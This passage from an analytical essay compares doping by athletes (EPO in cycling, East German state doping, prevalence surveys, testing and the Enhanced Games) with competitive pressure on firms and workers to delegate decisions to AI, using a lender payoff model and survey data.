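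Professional cycling in the 1990s is the best-known case of athletes doping to keep up with rivals. The drug was erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Endurance athletes already trained at altitude to raise their natural EPO levels, and Kayser and de Block say athletes quickly adopted injections because they were simpler. Synthetic EPO went on sale in the late 1980s, and sports authorities had no test for it until 2000, so for about a decade riders could use it with almost no risk of a positive test.

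In 1997 the International Cycling Union began barring riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50 percent of their blood, a level it considered dangerous. The limit probably protected riders from the worst risks, but it also showed them how much EPO they could get away with. It also favored riders with naturally low levels. A rider whose natural level was 42 percent could gain eight points by using EPO, while a rider at 48 percent could gain only two.

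Many riders who later confessed to doping said, as Lance Armstrong did, that they could not compete without it. Their accounts need some caution, because a cheat looks less guilty if everyone else was cheating too. Some riders also faced pressure from their own teams, which were trying to keep up with other teams. In 1998, for example, a French police investigation found that staff of the Festina team had organised doping for its riders. Researchers still debate how much EPO helps elite athletes, so part of the pressure may have come from belief that the drug worked.

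In East Germany, competition explains the government's behaviour much better than the athletes'. According to Spitzer and Bley (2026), in *Staatsdoping im DDR-Leistungssport* ("State doping in East German elite sport"), the government wanted medals as proof that socialism was superior to capitalism. In 1969 the ruling party set targets for the 1972 Munich Olympics, where East Germany would compete under its own flag for the first time. It moved money from expensive team sports to individual sports that offered many medals. A secret plan in 1974 put doping under central control.

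Spitzer and Bley cite estimates that the programme affected up to 15,000 athletes, most of them minors. Coaches and doctors passed the drugs off as protein or vitamins, mixed them into food, or gave them as chocolate or nasal sprays. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that one secret dissertation described trainers handing out coloured pills to young athletes who didn't know what they were. The official starting age was 16, but a clause about "biological maturity" let officials start children younger, some while still at primary school. Anyone who refused faced threats, for example to their education.

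Some athletes knew about the doping. Franke and Berendonk report that most female athletes accepted the masculinising effects of testosterone injections, while some refused to take part in that extra programme. A talented woman in the 1970s, they write, had to choose between taking the drug and giving up competitive sport. That is direct coercion, or close to it. Because some athletes faced that choice and children given disguised steroids had no choice, the 15,000 can't all be counted as people who gave in to pressure from rivals.

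Rivalry between countries better explains why doping spread. When East Germany began giving steroids to men in 1966, strength athletes in many countries, notably the United States, already used them widely. East Germany then went further by giving them to women, in whom they worked especially well. Franke and Berendonk say that the practice spread to other Eastern Bloc countries and, from the mid-1970s, to the West, including West Germany and the United States.

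The athletes bore the harm. Of the former East German athletes who were medically assessed, 75 percent had osteoarthritis, compared with 28.7 percent of Germans aged 50 to 59. Healthy athletes had less reason to come forward for assessment, so the rate among everyone in the programme is probably lower. Extreme training also contributed, though the steroids made some of that training possible. After reunification, prosecutors charged 67 people. Courts convicted 49 of them, and 17 of those convicted received suspended prison sentences.

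### How many athletes dope?

Positive tests can't show how common doping is, because a test detects only certain drugs for a limited time. In 2011 researchers working with the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) instead surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events, the athletics World Championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. More than nine in ten of those approached agreed to take part.

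Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, asked about knowingly doping in the past 12 months, using the same randomised response method as the survey of German-speaking surgeons. Suppose 390 of 900 athletes say "yes". The 300 or so who get the harmless question account for about 150 of those answers, so the other 240 come from the 600 who get the doping question, a rate of 40 percent. In general, if a share *p* of people get the sensitive question and a share *λ* of everyone says "yes", the estimated rate is

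(*λ* − (1 − *p*)/2) / *p*.

The survey estimate was 43.6 percent at Daegu (95 percent confidence interval 39.4 to 47.9) and 57.1 percent at Doha (52.4 to 61.8). But only 2 of 440 athletes tested positive at Daegu (0.5 percent) and 24 of 670 at Doha (3.6 percent). The survey covered a whole year and the tests a much shorter time, so the figures would differ even if the tests were perfect.

Athletes had to press "yes" twice on the survey's opening screens, and some may have kept pressing it without reading, which could have inflated the estimates. If the true rate at Daegu were 21 percent, about a fifth of athletes answering "yes" automatically would be enough to produce an estimate of 43.6 percent. Ulrich and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without the fastest 30 percent or more of respondents. The estimates fell to 30–31 percent at Daegu and 45–49 percent at Doha, which they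 treat as lower bounds.

The researchers also tried a second method, the single sample count. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one saying that they had knowingly doped in the past year. They reported only how many were true, with "0 or 5" as a single option because an answer of 5 alone would reveal doping. Each birthday statement is true for about half of people, so the average count should be 2 if nobody doped and higher if some did.

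The actual averages were 1.80 at Daegu and 1.95 at Doha, counting "0 or 5" as zero. Taken literally, these averages imply a negative doping rate. Many athletes must therefore have reported too few true statements, and any estimate of doping depends on why they did.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) assumed that some athletes ignored the instructions and picked one of the three lowest options at random. On that assumption, 21.2 percent had doped at Daegu and 10.6 percent at Doha. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) replied that athletes may have lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. If athletes had some chance of missing each true statement, the same answers imply that at least 36.7 percent had doped at Daegu and 39.9 percent at Doha.

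| Method | Doping, Daegu | Doping, Doha | Supplements, Doha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 0.5% | 3.6% | – |
| Randomised response | 43.6% | 57.1% | 70.1% |
| Randomised response, without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% | 64–65% |
| Single sample count, if some picked a low number | 21.2% | 10.6% | 8.6% |
| Single sample count, if athletes lost count | 36.7% | 39.9% | 55.3% |

The statistics don't settle the dispute, because the low-number explanation fits the Daegu answers better and the lost-count explanation fits the Doha answers better. The supplements question, which the researchers added as a check, counts strongly against the lowest estimates. Earlier studies suggest that about 70 percent of elite athletes take supplements, so 8.6 percent is hard to believe. Petróczi and colleagues also examined 653 forms athletes had filled in for drug tests, and about 37 percent listed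 supplements taken in the previous few days alone. If the method misses most supplement users, it may also miss most dopers.

But the randomised response figures may be too high. Petróczi and colleagues point to another study that tried both methods on the same athletes and got 55.4 percent from randomised response and 12.8 percent from the single sample count. Because the gap recurs in a different group, it probably comes from the methods. Blood samples, which don't depend on honesty or arithmetic, suggest that 18 percent of endurance athletes at Daegu had manipulated their blood. That figure leaves out steroids and most other drugs, so doping of all kinds was probably more common among those athletes. A reasonable estimate for Daegu seems to be between a fifth and two-fifths. The estimates for Doha differ too much to give a useful range.

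The choice of estimate greatly affects how well testing seems to work. The randomised response figures give about one positive test for every 96 dopers at Daegu and one for every 16 at Doha, assuming that the tested athletes were typical. The lowest estimates give one for every 47 at Daegu and one for every three at Doha.

World championships are also unusual. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies that used randomised response and similar methods. Among competitive athletes, from school teams to the international elite, the estimated rate of doping in the past year was 14.1 percent in studies covering several sports and 12.7 percent in studies of a single sport. These figures are uncertain too, because in the studies that checked, an average of 29 percent of participants had not followed the instructions. Several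 members of this team, including Petróczi, also worked on the lower estimates for 2011.

*Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (Davoren, Rulison and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked 1,398 elite athletes directly about each type of banned substance. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent reported using at least one in the past year, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers. The most common was cannabis during competition, at 4.2 percent, which few people would take to improve their performance. Only 2.9 percent reported using anything from the categories that athletes mainly use to dope. Some users probably hid their use because the country's anti-doping agency had announced the survey, even though an outside team ran it.

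Nearly all of these estimates are well above the roughly 1 percent of tests that come back positive each year, though most also suggest that the majority of athletes had not doped in the past year. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone faces the same payoffs, everyone would join a harmful race. But real athletes differ in how much they fear the drugs, the tests and the shame, and many seem not to dope even where the prize depends almost entirely on rank.

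### Would athletes die to win?

In 1984, the American doctor Bob Goldman reported that 103 of 198 top athletes, or 52 percent, said they would take a drug that guaranteed victory in every competition for five years and then killed them. The answers to this famous question, known as the *Goldman dilemma*, suggest that elite athletes hardly care about risk.

Moston, Hutchinson and Engelberg traced Goldman's dilemma to its origins in *Dying to Win?* (2017) and found very little research behind it. Goldman borrowed the idea from another doctor, Gabe Mirkin, who had asked runners about a pill that would kill them within a year. Neither described how he chose his athletes. Goldman asked people he knew, mostly weightlifters and field athletes, and wrote about their answers in a book arguing that athletes would do anything to win. Later writers added details to his account, including a claim that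 he had repeated the survey every two years. In 2016 the chief executive of UK Anti-Doping cited the dilemma to a parliamentary inquiry.

Connor, Woolf and Mazanov put the question to 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada (*Would they dope?*, 2013). Only two accepted a drug that was illegal, undetectable and fatal after five years. Thirteen accepted when the drug was legal but still fatal, and 25 accepted when it was illegal but the question did not mention death. The researchers interviewed some athletes in person and gave others an anonymous questionnaire on a laptop, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

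These athletes were 21 years old on average and only a fifth had competed internationally, so Olympic finalists might answer differently. Doping also carried more stigma than in the 1980s, which could have made athletes less willing to admit temptation. Still, 88 percent said they would refuse an undetectable drug that guaranteed a gold medal. More athletes said they would take a legal drug than an illegal one, even though neither could be detected. Like the students who responded to a university ban that carried no penalty, some athletes seem to care about a rule for its own sake.

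Goldman's dilemma measures how much risk someone would accept for a win. It leaves out whether rivals dope, so even his original result would not have shown that athletes dope because others do.

### Urine tests, whereabouts and the blood passport

For decades, testers mostly collected urine at competitions, so an athlete could build muscle on steroids for months and stop early enough for the traces to disappear. East German records included the dates each athlete had to stop taking the drugs. Berendonk, who had reached the discus final at the 1968 Olympics, warned soon afterwards that hormones threatened women's sport and proposed testing athletes outside competitions. She and Franke write that the idea met with "hostile silence" and that officials did not adopt it for almost two decades.

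Modern testing relies on three further measures. The first is *strict liability*, which makes athletes responsible for any banned substance in their samples, however it got there. Without this rule, testers would have to prove intent, and almost anyone could blame a contaminated supplement. But innocent athletes also get punished. Kayser and de Block cite an estimate that up to 40 percent of athletes who test positive may not have meant to dope.

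Whereabouts rules make surprise tests possible. Athletes in the main testing pools have to report where they will be each day, including a one-hour slot when a tester can find them. Few other workers have to accept this much surveillance. Any combination of three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months counts as a violation.

The *athlete biological passport* can reveal doping without finding the drug. Testers record an athlete's blood values over months or years, and software flags results that are unusual for that person. Someone who takes EPO, for example, may have an unusually high concentration of red cells, then unusually few young ones after the injections stop. Experts then look for innocent explanations, such as illness or altitude training. Cycling introduced the passport in 2008, and other sports followed.

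There is some evidence that these controls reduced the most extreme doping. The International Cycling Union recorded fewer extreme blood values after it introduced the passport. In women's athletics, several records from the 1980s lasted for decades after surprise testing began and the East German programme ended. Marita Koch's 400-metre record, set for East Germany in 1985, still stood forty years later despite better tracks, shoes and training. But the programme collapsed around the time that testing spread, so the records can't show how much each contributed.

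It is harder to show that fewer athletes dope. Petróczi and colleagues cite passport data suggesting that blood doping among endurance athletes fell between the 2011 and 2013 World Championships, from 18 percent (uncertainty range 14 to 22) to 15 percent (12 to 19). The ranges overlap, so the rate may not have fallen. No one has repeated the 2011 surveys at the same events with the same questions.

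Athletes also adapted to testing. After the EPO test arrived, some cyclists went back to storing their own blood and reinfusing it before races, which the test could not detect. Others took EPO in very small doses. A 2011 experiment by Ashenden and colleagues found that the passport's markers at the time did not flag such microdosing. This suggests that the passport limited how much athletes took even where it didn't stop them from doping. That limit is still useful, because smaller doses should give users less advantage over clean rivals and do them less harm.

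*To Dope or Not to Dope*, a survey that shares its title with the study of Swiss students, asked 645 elite athletes to imagine deciding whether to dope. Legal sanctions, social sanctions and side effects were among the strongest deterrents. But according to the penalty formula, a sanction deters only athletes who think they have a real chance of getting caught.

### When the tester would rather not know

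Drug testing relies on testers who want to catch dopers, but in East Germany the testers were helping them. Franke and Berendonk found that much of the secret steroid research took place at the country's research institute for sport and its Central Doping Control Laboratory. Scientists there understood how the tests worked, and several helped develop ways of giving drugs that international controls would miss.

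In a more recent case, the lawyer Richard McLaren, who investigated for WADA, reported in 2016 that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in or benefited from a state scheme to hide positive tests. The Moscow laboratory reported positive samples as negative. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials passed athletes' urine through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and swapped it for clean urine collected earlier, so a more sensitive test would not have caught the doping.

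Even honest organisers can be reluctant to find doping. The economists Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp modelled the problem in *Nobody's Innocent* (2016) by adding customers, such as spectators and sponsors, to the usual game between athletes and testers. Customers want clean sport, but if they withdraw their support after a scandal, the organiser loses money by exposing one. The organiser therefore has a reason to test weakly, and doping continues because athletes can see this. Spectators who boycott a sport after a scandal may thus contribute to the doping they object to. Some may even prefer not to know about it, because they can enjoy a race more if they believe it is clean.

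Buechel and colleagues argue that organisers need to be open about their testing, including the negative results, so that customers can tell a clean sport from one whose organisers aren't looking for doping. They think openness alone would not be enough, because organisers would still have a reason to avoid finding positive tests if customers punished every one.

The history of the 2011 surveys fits this account, though it doesn't prove that anyone wanted to hide the results. The paper was published nearly six years after the data were collected. Ulrich and colleagues attribute the delay to negotiations over who had the authority to publish, first between WADA and the world athletics federation and then between the federation and the researchers. They state that neither organisation restricted their analysis or what they wrote. By the time the paper came out, the main result had appeared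 in the *New York Times* and on the website of a British parliamentary committee.

Publishing high estimates may itself encourage doping. If some athletes would stay clean as long as most rivals did, reading that half of those rivals dope could persuade a few to start. Keeping the figures secret is hardly better, since athletes would then rely on rumour.

### Would legal doping escalate?

Some critics think sport should stop trying to eliminate doping. Kayser and de Block argue that the ban has failed to end doping while putting athletes under heavy surveillance and punishing some innocent people. They also say the ban makes the drugs harder to study, so athletes and doctors know less about which ones are dangerous. They suggest that authorities could take apparently low-risk substances, such as the heart drug meldonium, off the banned list and monitor the athletes who use them. Another option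 they suggest is to allow a drug up to a medical limit, as cycling in effect did with EPO under the 50 percent rule.

Opponents of legal doping fear a *Red Queen effect*, in which every athlete would take more and more, so that nobody would gain on anyone and everyone's health would get worse. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The philosopher Eric Chwang uses a version of this argument to defend the ban. He argues that if athletes would all prefer that nobody doped, a rule that stops all of them gives them what they want.

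Kayser and de Block object that drugs would change the ranking, and they argue that the best dose is often well below a dangerous one. A modest dose of a beta blocker, for example, can steady a shooter's hands, but too much would make him shoot worse. They also find no sign of unusually high death rates among athletes before modern testing, except possibly in the East German programme. They note that former Olympians and Tour de France riders tend to live longer than other people.

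The point about dosage is a good one, but the East German shot-putter shows its limits. In 1969 she took up to 15 mg of steroid a day and threw 20.10 metres. By 1972 her dose had reached 35 mg a day, and her best throw was 20.22 metres. As Kayser and de Block would expect, the benefit did not grow in line with the dose. Yet the state programme kept raising the dose, because 12 centimetres can be the difference between gold and silver. An athlete who chose her own dose might have stopped sooner because of the side effects.

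The evidence from athletes' long lives is weaker. People who reach the Olympics or the Tour are already unusually fit, and many don't smoke, so they could outlive the public even if doping shortened their lives. A fair study would compare athletes who doped with similar athletes who didn't, which is difficult when doping is secret.

A medical limit would also need policing, because athletes just under it would have the same reason to exceed it that athletes now have to break the ban. Riders quickly learned to thin their blood before a check. According to the evidence the US Anti-Doping Agency published against Armstrong in 2012, his team doctor smuggled saline past a tester for this purpose in 1998. A limit might still be safer than a ban that many people ignore, particularly if doctors could supervise drug use openly.

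Opponents of doping can also cite differences in how athletes respond to drugs. If drugs change the ranking, some people will win because their bodies respond well to a drug, and the philosopher Sigmund Loland argues that this reduces the role of talent and training. Kayser and de Block answer that nobody earns their genes or their childhood diet either. We can't use pharmacology to decide how far sport should reward each kind of luck, because that depends on what sport is for.

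Kayser and de Block are probably right that an endless spiral is not inevitable, since side effects, falling returns and fear would stop many athletes at some point. But doping doesn't have to escalate forever to leave athletes worse off. If legalisation moved most of them from no drugs to one moderately harmful drug, and they stayed there, they would still suffer the harm while the advantage largely cancelled out. Those who now stay clean would have the most to lose, because they would have to dope or fall behind rivals who could dope openly. Kayser and de Block also point out that anti-doping has its own arms race, in which better tests lead to better evasion and then to more surveillance. The head of a world association of Olympians once suggested implanting microchips in athletes.

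### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 athletes competed openly on performance-enhancing drugs at the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas. The organisers had promised to show what the human body could do without a ban on doping. One swimmer beat the world record for 50 metres, finishing in 20.81 seconds, but nobody beat a record in any other event. Athletes who had not taken drugs won some events against others who had.

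Those wins suggest that doping doesn't decide every contest, but the field was small and included athletes past their best years, so differences in talent and form could easily outweigh the effect of a drug. In an Olympic final, where the competitors are much closer together, a gain of 1 percent could change the winner. The drugged athletes also had little time to prepare. The East German shot-putter took 11 weeks to gain her two metres, and the distances she threw while off the drug kept improving over four years of treatment.

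The record swim is just as hard to interpret, because the rules allowed racing suits that increase buoyancy and reduce drag, which ordinary competitions ban. At the 2009 world championships in Rome, the last before the ban, swimmers broke 43 world records. A fast time in such a suit could be due to the drugs, the suit, the swimmer's own improvement or a mix of these. To separate these causes, the same swimmers would have to race in the same suits with and without drugs, preferably without knowing whether they had taken any.

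The event could not test the Red Queen argument either, because escalation would appear over several seasons, as athletes saw what the winners took and decided whether to match it. Researchers would need to track doses, results and health over that time, and find out how many athletes left the sport because they didn't want to take the drugs.

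## How does handing a decision to AI differ from taking a drug?

The payoff model can describe both taking a drug and handing a decision to AI, but its values differ between the two, and it does not cover several other differences.

| | Performance drugs | Delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gain | Small or doubtful in rested people | Potentially large, and growing |
| Rank gain | Present, especially in sport | Present, especially between firms and states |
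| Private cost | Harm to the user's body | Errors, liability and lost skill |
| Outside cost | Usually small | Often falls on customers, patients or civilians |
| Who decides | The person who took the drug | The system, openly or in effect |
| Stopping | The drug wears off | Skills, staff and procedures take time to rebuild |
| Ceiling on the benefit | The human body | No fixed ceiling so far |
| Social attitude | Stigma and bans | Praise and sometimes orders |

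### The four quantities

Drugs add little to the thinking of healthy people who have slept. Roberts and colleagues pooled trials and found an overall effect of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person on methylphenidate would outscore about 58 percent of people on a placebo, compared with 50 percent if the drug had no effect. On harder tasks there may be no gain. Bowman and colleagues gave volunteers knapsack puzzles and found that they spent almost as long on the easiest ones when taking methylphenidate as on the hardest ones when taking a placebo, yet did no better with the drug than with the placebo.

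AI can offer much more than a drug. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than loans approved by people and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones.

Some of that profit might disappear if every lender used the algorithm. A lender that turns away a bad borrower may just send him to a competitor, and the competitor can buy similar software. The experiment can't separate what a lender gains at its competitors' expense from what all lenders would gain by making fewer loans that fail.

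States also compete for rank. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states try to preserve their power relative to one another and that successful AI adoption will be "a determining factor in national strength". If so, a government may adopt AI because its rivals have, even if it doubts that this will make the world better off.

The harm from a drug falls on the person who takes it, often within a day. One navigator in Pugh's study had a "hangover" from Benzedrine. When an organisation delegates to AI, the harm comes from errors, legal liability and staff forgetting how to do the work. This harm can take years to appear, and the manager who chose to automate may have left by then. That manager may therefore act as if delegating did the organisation almost no harm.

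Drugs mostly harm the user, although a stimulant that clouds a driver's judgment can kill someone else. But when AI makes decisions about loans, medical treatment or military targets, those decisions directly affect other people. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A record that looks neutral can do this if it tracks something lenders aren't allowed to consider, such as race. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group Better Markets' complaint that a federal regulator's guidance ignores such risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. A flaw in a model can also harm more people than one loan officer's prejudice, because it can affect every application the model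 scores.

### What the model leaves out

An airman made overconfident by Benzedrine still made his own decisions, but someone who works with an AI system may not, even with full power to overrule it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen, who asked people to decide pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants formally decided every case, but the algorithm shaped the results because they anchored on its score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

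The problem gets worse when a system repeatedly asks for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review their actions, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

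It is also easier to stop taking a drug than to take back a decision handed to AI. Bowman and colleagues tested the same volunteers on three drugs and a placebo, with at least a week between sessions for the drugs to wear off. Some effects last, such as the joint problems of former East German athletes. In 1941 Bartlett warned the RAF that people who took Benzedrine repeatedly would "come to rely upon it more than upon their own internal resources". But if an air force had stopped issuing the tablets, its crews would still have known how to fly.

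Lenders found it hard to go back to human judgment when COVID-19 arrived. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared American car loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders switched between automated and human approval. Before the pandemic, the two methods performed about equally well for these borrowers. Once it began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Human staff had responded by lending less and for shorter periods, and Khoei suggests that they could anticipate layoffs that the models had no data on. Lenders that used both methods moved only a little work to people, because their staff were already at capacity and hiring was slow. A lender with no human staff left would presumably have found the change even harder.

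Habits across a whole society may be even harder to reverse. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that people who each have good reason to rely on AI can together lower shared standards of knowledge. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that then becomes locked in, building on economist Brian Arthur's work on technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. A new user of such a technology may do better with a popular product than with a superior rival. Hila's argument is theoretical, and Hila thinks shared norms and institutions could prevent this outcome.

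The body limits how much a drug can do. Repeated doses of modafinil did not stop mental performance from declining over a long period without sleep, according to the review *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*. More than doubling the East German shot-putter's steroid dose added only 12 centimetres to her best throw. By contrast, *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites research finding that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. A firm that had good reasons to reject last year's system therefore has to decide again this year, and each improvement increases what it loses by refusing.

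Attitudes toward the two differ just as sharply. An RAF researcher wrote after the war that pilots "naturally, did not like being doped", while some employers now rank their staff by how much they use AI. Because of these attitudes, employees may conceal drug use in surveys but exaggerate their use of AI to please a manager, so surveys could understate drug use and overstate delegation.

### Two lenders and their borrowers

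Banks already let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Suppose that two lenders, Ash and Birch, compete for the same customers, and each can let an AI system approve or refuse loans. The values below are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

- *g* = 4, from lower staff costs and fewer bad loans, even when both use AI
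- *r* = 3, from customers who switch to whichever lender answers faster
- *c* = 2, for the lender's own errors, legal bills and lost expertise
- *e* = 3, for the harm each AI lender does to borrowers, such as wrongful refusals, compared with human loan officers

If only Ash uses AI, it gains 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 and Birch loses 3. If both use AI, each gains 4 − 2 = 2, so neither regrets it. But borrowers lose 3 per lender, which leaves society worse off by 1 per lender. In general, both lenders gain while society loses when

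*c* < *g* < *c* + *e*.

The lenders have no reason to ask for a rule against this. If courts make them compensate borrowers in full, the 3 moves from the outside cost to the private cost, which rises to 5. Both lenders still use AI, because 5 is less than *g* + *r* = 7, but each now loses 1. Liability has turned a profitable practice into a race that harms both lenders, which gives them a reason to support a limit on AI approvals.

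| | *g* | *r* | *c* | *e* | Each lender, if both use AI | Borrowers, per lender | Total, per lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI treats borrowers better than staff did | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| AI harms borrowers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Lenders pay for the harm | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Real lending could fit either of the first two rows. Khoei cites earlier studies in which automation reduced discrimination and helped more high-risk borrowers get credit without increasing defaults. During the pandemic, though, interest rates on automated loans rose, mainly for people with low incomes and low credit scores.

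In a slump, it matters whether a lender can go back to using loan officers. Suppose *g* falls to −1 because the AI keeps approving loans that fail, and *r* falls to 0 because nobody profits from winning those customers. Using AI now costs each lender 3 a year. Ash can return to its loan officers at once if it has kept them. But if Birch has dismissed its own and would have to spend 5 to rebuild the department, it loses less by keeping the AI unless it expects the slump to last at least two years.

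The example treats *g* as fixed, but it can shrink if both lenders buy the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms hiring from the same candidates, a setting they compare to lending. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. The second firm has an independent ranking if each firm uses its own human evaluator, but if both use the same algorithm, it takes the next candidate on the same list, and one bad ranking can mislead both. They prove that, under certain conditions, there is an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators which each firm would adopt whatever the other did, even though both firms would do better on average if both kept their evaluators.

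Later work shows a limit to this loss. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that under broad assumptions the firms together still get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. They find this reassuring, but the result counts only the value of the people hired and leaves out the harm to an applicant whom every firm rejects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that one algorithm could pool the information used by several separate ones and perform as well or better. Using the same model can therefore lower the firms' combined gain, but it does not have to.

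### Calculators and autopilots

If AI judgment is simply better than human judgment, doping is the wrong comparison. Handing over a decision would be more like an accountant buying a calculator or an airline using autopilot, which few people see as a trap.

Krook illustrates this objection with self-driving cars. According to insurance data, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. On these figures, a person who insists on driving endangers others. Krook still opposes handing most decisions to AI, even AI that serves people's interests, arguing that no reward can make up for losing autonomy. This argument is hard to accept for driving, since a passenger who avoids a serious injury has not lost control of her life. It is more plausible for voting or choosing a partner, where part of the value lies in making the choice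 oneself.

The objection holds for many tasks, and in the model those tasks are cases of beneficial adoption. But a race to adopt AI can still be harmful even when the AI is better. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof, both firms end up worse off even though the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluator.

Calculators and autopilots are also easier to trust than many AI systems. Anyone can check a sum, and engineers can test an autopilot on a well-defined task. AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. Even with conventional automation, the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to take over when it fails, which Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony. Airlines can have pilots practise in simulators. A lender could have its loan officers practise too,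 but it would be paying for skills that seem unnecessary until the system fails.

Whether a person or an algorithm judges better can also change with conditions. In the car-loan experiment, the algorithm had its biggest advantage on risky loans. During the pandemic, the extra defaults at fully automated lenders came mainly from riskier borrowers. A lender that had handed its riskiest loans to an algorithm because of the experiment would have been the most exposed to those defaults.

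### Five predictions

If competition pushes people to delegate as it pushed some athletes to dope, five things should happen.

1. *Adoption runs ahead of the evidence.* A firm that waits for a careful trial gives up the rank gain to rivals that don't wait. Many North American students took stimulants to study, although one review found only "very weak evidence" that such drugs improve thinking. The Adderall trial in *Enhancement stimulants* found no effect on any of its measures. The RAF is a mixed case, because it tested Benzedrine for about two years, then approved it while asking for more flights to check the results. The prediction would look wrong if most firms compared AI with their own staff, and waited for the results, before handing over decisions that rivals had already automated.

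2. *Adoption is faster where rewards depend on rank.* In the model, a larger rank gain makes people accept a larger private cost. Doping was far more common among athletes at Daegu than drug use for mental performance was among German employees, though the athletes' drugs also worked better. It would count against this prediction if lenders with no local competitor automated their approvals as quickly as similar lenders in crowded markets.

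3. *Refusal stays formally allowed while becoming costly.* This is the indirect coercion that many cyclists of the 1990s later described. RAF crews, on the other hand, seem to have refused Benzedrine without penalty. The prediction fails if workers who decline AI have the same pay and prospects as their colleagues years after most of those colleagues adopted it. It also fails if employers simply make AI compulsory.

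4. *Everyone gains less than the early adopters did.* The rank gain cancels out once everyone uses the aid. The drug case is EPO, which should have given a rider less of an edge once his rivals had it too, though nobody has measured how much less. Evidence against the prediction would be that late adopters gained as much as early ones, and that the early ones kept what they had won. Researchers would have to compare firms using the same version of a system, because latecomers usually get a better one.

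5. *Limits that exclude consequential decisions erode under pressure.* Such limits apply where falling behind can hurt most. The drug case is the RAF's short-lived limit on giving Benzedrine to decision-makers, though German drug use was not what ended it. In mortgage lending, where a person used to make the loan decision, AI agents are moving deeper into the process, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). The prediction would be wrong if rules that reserved loan refusals for people lasted for years while competitors without such rules gained customers. They would have to last in practice as well as on paper, which auditors could check by planting errors in the AI's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch.

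Three of these predictions could come true without a harmful race, simply because AI was better. Firms might adopt it before formal trials because the benefits were obvious, refusing might put firms at a disadvantage because human work was worse, and limits might erode because they did more harm than good. Comparing early with late adopters is more informative, because a tool with only a shared gain should help both equally. Comparing crowded markets with local monopolies would show whether rivalry speeds adoption, but rivalry can also speed the spread of good tools. To show that a race was harmful, researchers would also need evidence that the lenders, or the lenders and borrowers together, would be better off if all the lenders held back.

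## Does competition push workers and firms to let AI decide?

Surveys often combine using AI, feeling pressure to use it, and letting it make decisions, but these can occur separately. An employee who has a chatbot tidy up her emails still makes her own decisions. Another may feel pushed to use AI and resist, while a third lets it decide almost everything without being pressured. Competition causes people to cede decisions to AI only if pressure from rivals leads them to delegate.

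In GoTo's *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026), 60 percent of employees said they feel pressured to use AI to boost their productivity, and 50 percent said they rely on it too much. Schawbel (2026) cites both figures in a *Fortune* commentary, *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum*, as findings from 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers. Half of the 2,500 were IT decision-makers, so the figures on employees come from 1,250 office workers in ten countries. GoTo sells AI products, and Schawbel's research firm helped produce the report.

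| What the employees reported | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work | 82% | Use |
| Feel pressured to use it to boost productivity | 60% | Pressure |
| Say performance reviews consider AI use | 47% | Pressure |
| Say they rely on it too much | 50% | Reliance |
| Don't consistently check its output in high-stakes work | 55% | Close to delegation |
| Trust it more than their own judgment | 28% | Close to delegation |

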